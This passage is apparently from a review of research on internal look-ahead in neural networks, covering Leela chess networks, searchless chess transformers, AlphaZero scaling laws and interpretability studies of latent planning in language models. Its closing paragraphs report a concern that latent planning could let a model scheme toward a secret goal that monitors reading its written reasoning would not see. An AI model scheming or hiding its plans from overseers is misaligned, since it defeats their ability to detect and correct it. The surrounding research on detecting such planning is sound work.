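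The training objective doesn't favor these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the harder forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average. They argue that positions like these were too rare in training to correct the prior. The last layer adds about 600 Elo points overall, so removing it would not be a remedy. With enough external search, the full engine recovers the forgotten solutions, but the last layer makes this take longer.

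### Strength without external search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how well transformers can play chess without a search program. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave 15.3 billion training examples. Their transformers learned to predict these estimates. To choose a move, a model evaluates each legal move in a separate forward pass, about 30 passes in a typical position, and picks the one it rates highest.

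The table compares these models with Leela and Stockfish in the same tournament and on 10,000 puzzles.

| Player | External search | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | None | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | None | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy head | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value head | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
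| Leela, full engine | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Ruoss and colleagues describe this Leela network as convolutional, but its name and dimensions match those of the transformer that Jenner and colleagues analysed.

Larger models were stronger. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 rating points, or about 60 per doubling, and the next doubling added 40. With only three sizes and an uncertainty of about 15 points in each rating, these results can't show whether the gains are shrinking. More data also helped models of every size. Models of 7 million parameters or more overfitted when trained on 10,000 games, but not on 100,000.

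Depth had a less regular effect. Among models with the same number of parameters, those with 2 layers solved 55% of puzzles and those with 4 layers solved 41%, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers all solved about 80%. Ruoss and colleagues note that extra layers could let a transformer carry out more steps of a search. Extra layers could equally help it recognise complicated positions, which also takes several steps.

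The paper's model reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs there. In these games, when the model's five best moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99%, the researchers checked them with Stockfish and, if Stockfish confirmed this, played its choice among them. Without this step, the model sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game.

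High ratings are weak evidence of internal search. The 270-million-parameter transformer and Leela's policy head have almost the same rating, yet the policy head fails more than twice as many puzzles. A rating averages over many positions, most of which may not require a long calculation, just as ordinary random graphs rarely require a long lookahead. A network can also play better because it represents the board better. Ruoss and colleagues report that Chessformer, a newer design from the Leela team, outperforms their models at a similar size with less computation because it has features tailored to chess.

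### Trading training for search in Hex

External search and training can partly replace each other. Jones (2021) trained agents with AlphaZero, the method on which Leela builds, to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. He varied the size of the board as well as the computation spent on training. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises the result, the rating followed

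Elo = k · log C + b

where C is the training computation. The slope k was the same for every board size, but the performance available for a fixed amount of computation fell predictably as the board grew. Elo is itself a logarithm of playing strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of winning. Strength therefore grows as a power of C. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* reports that Neumann and Gros found similar power laws in Connect Four and Pentago, for network size as well as training computation.

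Jones also found that an agent with more training can keep the same strength with less search during play, and that this trade-off is predictable. A network that evaluates positions more accurately needs less search whether or not it looks ahead internally, so this result doesn't show that training moves the search into the network.

The smoothness of the curves doesn't show whether the networks look ahead, either. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* finds that the frequencies of game positions follow Zipf's law, so a few positions are very common and most are rare. In one theory of language-model scaling, models learn tasks in order of frequency, which would produce a power law. If the same is true of board games, a network could become steadily stronger by learning to play rarer positions well, without looking any further ahead.

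Measuring look-ahead directly in networks of different sizes would help separate these explanations. The detailed experiments by Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues all use the same 15-layer Leela network, so they can't show whether look-ahead reaches further as networks grow.

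## Do language models plan ahead, and does planning grow with size?

Ordinary text usually has no set goal, unlike a chess or graph problem, so it is hard to tell what a language model would be planning for. Researchers therefore often study rhyming couplets. The last word of the second line has to rhyme with the first line, and the model has to write several other words before it gets there. It could improvise, looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it could choose the last word early and write the line to lead up to it. Researchers call choosing the word early "latent planning" when the choice exists only in the model's activations.

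### Transcoders and feature circuits

The best-known evidence for latent planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a tool called a transcoder to trace how the model completes a couplet.

Single neurons in an MLP usually respond to several unrelated concepts, so their activations are hard to read. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to imitate an MLP with units that are easier to interpret. It receives the MLP's input h and computes

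z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where ĥ is its estimate of the MLP's output, f is an activation function such as ReLU, and training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. The vector z has many more entries than h, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any one input. Each entry is a feature, which ideally responds to a single concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers too.

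To build a feature circuit for one prompt, researchers replace the model's MLPs with transcoders and add a correction for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. This makes the connections between features linear, so they can calculate how much each active feature directly raises another feature or the logit of an output token. The circuit is the graph of these effects, usually cut down to the most influential ones.

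A feature circuit can't explain why a head attends where it does, because the attention patterns are fixed. It also describes a substitute for the model, so researchers have to test it by changing features in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The main example from Lindsey and colleagues begins with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Important parts of the circuit for "rabbit" were at the newline token between the two lines. At that token, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise instead.

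To test whether these features mattered, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature taken from another poem. They repeated this at different positions in the prompt, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

The same features also influenced the words before the end of the line. In the circuit that produced "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features active before comparisons such as "like a". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead. When they had the model rewrite the whole line after such changes, the sentence structure changed to fit the new ending.

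They then activated "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about moonlight, the model wrote about a meadow's "verdant green". This doesn't rhyme with "light", so the planned word can override the rhyme.

The features therefore help determine the line, at least in these poems. It is less clear how often Haiku plans, because Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the transcoder missed such features or the model didn't plan.

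### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the Haiku result into a definition. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later.
- Backward planning: it also causes the model to write preceding words that make the planned word fit.

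Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and continues with "is Austin". A representation of Austin may already be active at "Texas" and cause the model to write "Austin" later. That would be forward planning but probably not backward planning, since the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

Decoding a future word from the activations does not show that either condition is met. If a model only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, although counting requires no plan. The decoded information might also have no effect on the output.

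Hanna and Ameisen illustrate this by repeating an experiment by Dong and colleagues, in which a model continues a story with a sentence about a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt could predict which of four common animals Llama-3 8B would choose, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced that token's activations in all layers with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the other animal appeared less than 10% of the time. The patch left earlier tokens unchanged, so the choice could partly depend on information stored there. But backward planning also looks unlikely, because the words before the animal, as in "a small, curious fox", would suit many other animals.

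### Choosing "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen used a simpler test than poetry, with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that plans to write "accountant" should first write "an". They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which required "an".

They measured each article's recall, the share of prompts requiring that article for which the model predicted it. Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a". For "an", the two smallest models always got it wrong, the middle two did better with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model passed 0.8.

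In the circuits for these prompts, a feature for "accountant" was active at "is" and raised the probability of "an", partly by activating other features that promote the article. Hanna and Ameisen then set the planning features they had found to zero where a model had answered correctly, and multiplied them by five where it had answered wrongly.

| Features changed | Effect of setting them to zero | Effect of multiplying them by five |
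|---|---|---|
| Planning features | "an" became less likely, with little change for "a" | "an" became much more likely, with almost no change for "a" |
| Planning features, with all other features frozen | Less harm | Harm as often as help |
| Random active features | Occasional harm | No improvement |

Models may use "a" by default and need a plan mainly to write "an", which would explain the difference between the articles. Boosting also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they already have some of the mechanism for planning. When these models failed on "an", they had far fewer active planning features than when they succeeded. The smallest models rarely had any active, while the largest had many even when it was wrong.

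The frozen condition controls for direct effects. A feature for "accountant" might raise the logit of "an" directly, without any further step from noun to article. Freezing the other features leaves only this direct route. Doing so made the effects much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through later features.

Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit and doesn't plan. Hanna and Ameisen point to a second task, in which the model reads that 4 of 5 dogs left, then has to write "is 1" instead of "are 1". The model is less likely to treat this verb and number as a unit. Smaller models got the subtraction right but often wrote the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters chose "is" every time, so the size needed for planning depends on the task.

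The ability did not extend evenly to other languages. For the Spanish articles "el" and "la", recall of "la" never exceeded 0.6, and changing the planning features had little effect, mainly because the models had few of them. In ten Chinese sentences that required a particular measure word before the noun, swapping planning features between sentences made the models produce the other sentence's measure word in up to 52% of cases. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, with different circuits for different tasks.

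### Rhyming without preparing the line

The same models did much less planning in poetry. Hanna and Ameisen gave them the first lines of 985 couplets. The largest model found an exact rhyme for about 60% of them, or about 80% if matching vowels also counted.

In the larger models, the circuit shows little sign of the rhyme for most of the second line. Towards the end, features that detect the approaching line ending become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, where other features represent the sound of the rhyme. The model copies this information forward and uses it to choose a word. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the line-ending features too early, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words early. When they suppressed them in couplets the models had rhymed, accuracy fell below 20%.

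To test for forward planning, researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated rhyme features from another couplet. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition.

To test for backward planning, they took the second lines written with and without this change and removed the last word from each. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme and let it finish both versions. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme when writing the changed line, that version should have produced the rhyme more often. The two versions produced it about equally often. In the larger models, the intervention changed the words before the rhyme more than random sampling would, but the new words didn't make the rhyme much more likely.

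A few couplets showed planning over shorter distances. In one, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen activated such features while the models continued simple children's stories. At best, with 14 billion parameters, only about 10% of outputs contained the feature's word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to fit it. This share grew with model size, but it depended on how strongly the features were activated.

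### Do smaller models plan too?

In *What's the plan?*, by contrast, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) describe implicit planning as a universal mechanism, present even in the smallest of the 23 open models they studied, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters.

Their method, which doesn't need transcoders, averages a model's activations over 85 first lines with one rhyme and subtracts the average for another. Adding 1.5 times this difference at a single token steers the model towards the first rhyme. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, and for most models the new rhyme appeared about as often as the natural one had without steering.

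Changing the rhyme by steering the representation of the first line's last word doesn't distinguish planning from improvisation. A model that looks back at that word only when it reaches the end of the second line should be redirected too. Maar and colleagues therefore also tested whether the earlier words of the second line prepared for the rhyme. They removed the first line and the second line's final word, then let the unsteered model finish what was left. It reached the target rhyme from lines written under steering nearly as often as it reached the original rhyme from ordinary lines.

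That is better evidence of backward planning, but the steering vector may carry subject matter as well as sound. Lines ending in "light" and "night" probably share more than a rhyme, and a second line on the same subject would be more likely to end in those words even without a plan. Hanna and Ameisen's test may instead have missed modest preparation in the second line, because they left the first line in view and the model could still get a rhyme from it.

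Maar and colleagues also found that steering a model towards a different answer to a question changed its choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. Yet the smallest Qwen-3 models never chose "an" when Hanna and Ameisen tested them. These results are compatible because Maar and colleagues measured whether steering shifted the choice, while Hanna and Ameisen measured whether models chose correctly without it. Maar and colleagues steered with the average difference between questions about an eye and questions about a heart, which includes any direct preference for one article. Their method therefore can't separate that preference from a plan for the noun, whereas the frozen condition does so for Qwen-3.

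### Where the model keeps the rhyme

If a model plans the second line in advance, the rhyme information may move from the last word of the first line to the newline, as it did in Haiku. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for this move in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the newline. The advantage of these probes over ones trained on the first token of the second line grew with model size in all three families. In Gemma-3, for example, the advantage rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

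Ma and Rui then patched the newline with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. This had a strong effect only in Gemma-3-27B. At layer 33, the patch made the model use the other couplet's rhyme 63% of the time, while patching the last word stopped working around layer 30. The interval is wide (48% to 78%) because they used only five pairs of prompts. In all the other models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the newline had almost no effect, even where the probes worked well. These models kept getting the rhyme from the last word.

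In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the newline. Patching only this route made the model produce the other rhyme 57% of the time, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the newline. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, so testing heads one at a time would have missed the circuit.

Maar and colleagues similarly found that steering at the newline worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In four couplets from Gemma2 9B, two attention heads that read the last word and the newline accounted for 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word.

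### Early commitment in small models

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reported that even Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B reproduce part of the Haiku result. The paper uses "prolepsis" for a pattern in which early layers determine an answer, attention heads carry it to the output and later layers don't correct it. A model can show this pattern without choosing a word in advance, because "early" refers to layers.

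The prompts stopped just before the rhyming word. In one, suppressing features for the expected "-out" rhyme and activating one for "around" raised the probability of "around" from about 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.46. This worked only at the final token of the prompt. A July 2026 revision of the paper acknowledges that Anthropic found a different position, and that changes at the newline have no effect on the rhyme in these models. Because the model had no words left to write before the rhyme, the result is compatible with improvisation.

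Jacopin also suggests that the number of layers matters more than the number of parameters. In the 16-layer Llama model, rhyming words appeared in the middle layers but faded before the output, while in the 26-layer Gemma model they persisted. The paper proposes that 16 layers are enough to find candidate rhymes but too few to select one. Its revised version presents this only as a hypothesis, since the two models also differ in training data and design.

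The paper finds the same pattern in factual recall. Replacing the activations for a question's subject in the first four layers changed 22.5% of Llama's answers, and replacing them in the last four changed none. This is weak evidence that the model can't reverse its decision. A change that late has few attention layers left to carry it to the final token, so it might have no effect even if the model could still correct itself.

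A follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), let small models write the whole last line of a poem. Activating a word's feature at the newline made Gemma 2 2B begin the line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't redirect the rhyme. Replacing all the activations at the newline with those from a poem with a different rhyme produced that rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change. This test needs no transcoder, so a failure to find the right features can't explain the result. It rules out an effect of more than about 1.4% at the newline in this model, but it doesn't rule out that the model uses rhyme information from the previous word.

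The table shows where interventions changed the rhyme.

| Models | Effective position | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Newline | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Gemma2 9B, Gemma3 27B | Last word of the first line, or newline | Maar and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B | Last word in earlier layers, newline in later ones | Ma and Rui |
| Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B | Last word | Ma and Rui |
| Larger Qwen-3 models, up to 14B | End of the first line | Hanna and Ameisen |
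| Gemma 2 2B | Token just before the rhyme, but not the newline | Jacopin |

### Does planning grow with size?

Whether planning grows with size depends on what counts as planning. In all three model families that Ma and Rui tested, information about future words is easier to decode in larger models. Forward planning and the choice of articles also improve with size in Qwen-3. But the newline has a causal role in Gemma2 9B and not in the larger Llama-3.1-70B, so that role doesn't depend on size alone.

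A model could still plan without using the newline if it reads the rhyme from the previous word early enough to shape the line. The effect of the rhyme information on the intermediate words is therefore stronger evidence of planning than its location. By that measure, the evidence for long-range planning is strongest in Haiku, mixed in the smaller open models, and mostly negative for Qwen-3 couplets.

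A difference between two models may also reflect the quality of their transcoders or the choice of features. In Jacopin's follow-up, injecting a different feature into Qwen3-0.6B increased the relative effect on the target word from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold, although the word's final probability was still below 1%. These factors could affect Hanna and Ameisen's counts of planning features, but not their measurements of unaided accuracy.

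The study covered only one model family because comparable transcoders for others were not available, and for Qwen3-32B it tested only the outputs. A trend within one family may not predict how another model of similar size works, as the contrast between Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B shows.

### Is planning a word a kind of search?

Writing towards a planned word rarely leads to a dead end, because English offers many ways to reach "rabbit", and if one phrase doesn't lead there, the next usually can. Haiku had two possible endings active at once, but Lindsey and colleagues don't show it comparing several routes to the same ending. The influence of "rabbit" on "like" resembles one step of backward chaining, with no sign of the longer chains that small models build on graphs.

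The choice of article is closer to a graph problem, because only one of the two branches, "a" and "an", can lead grammatically to "accountant". But once the model has chosen the noun, it can find the article with a single lookup, as in the two-edge path-star graphs that Xu and colleagues left out. Better performance on articles therefore doesn't show that larger models can look further ahead. None of the rhyme experiments tests whether a model can reject a plausible first word because all its continuations fail.

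### Why planning may come late

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn. A model has to represent the future word and learn how to prepare for it, and choosing an article takes different preparation from setting up a rhyme. The model may first learn simpler ways to reduce its loss, and then learn to plan only in common cases where planning improves many predictions.

Teacher forcing could weaken the incentive further, because the model gets the correct "an" in its next input even if it failed to predict that word. Hanna and Ameisen think that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs could create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its mistakes. Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, so later training may have some effect. But Hanna and Ameisen found no consistent advantage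 for instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models on articles and verbs.

Hanna and Ameisen worry that latent planning could help a model scheme, or work towards a secret goal. Researchers have caught models scheming by reading their written reasoning, which would not reveal a latent plan. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but argue that the upward trend justifies watching larger ones.

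Feature circuits are not yet suited to that. Few large open models have transcoders, and a hidden goal may never produce a single revealing word from which researchers could trace a circuit. Hanna and Ameisen propose tracing back instead from a direction in the activations that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. Researchers would first have to find such a direction and show that it affects what the model does.
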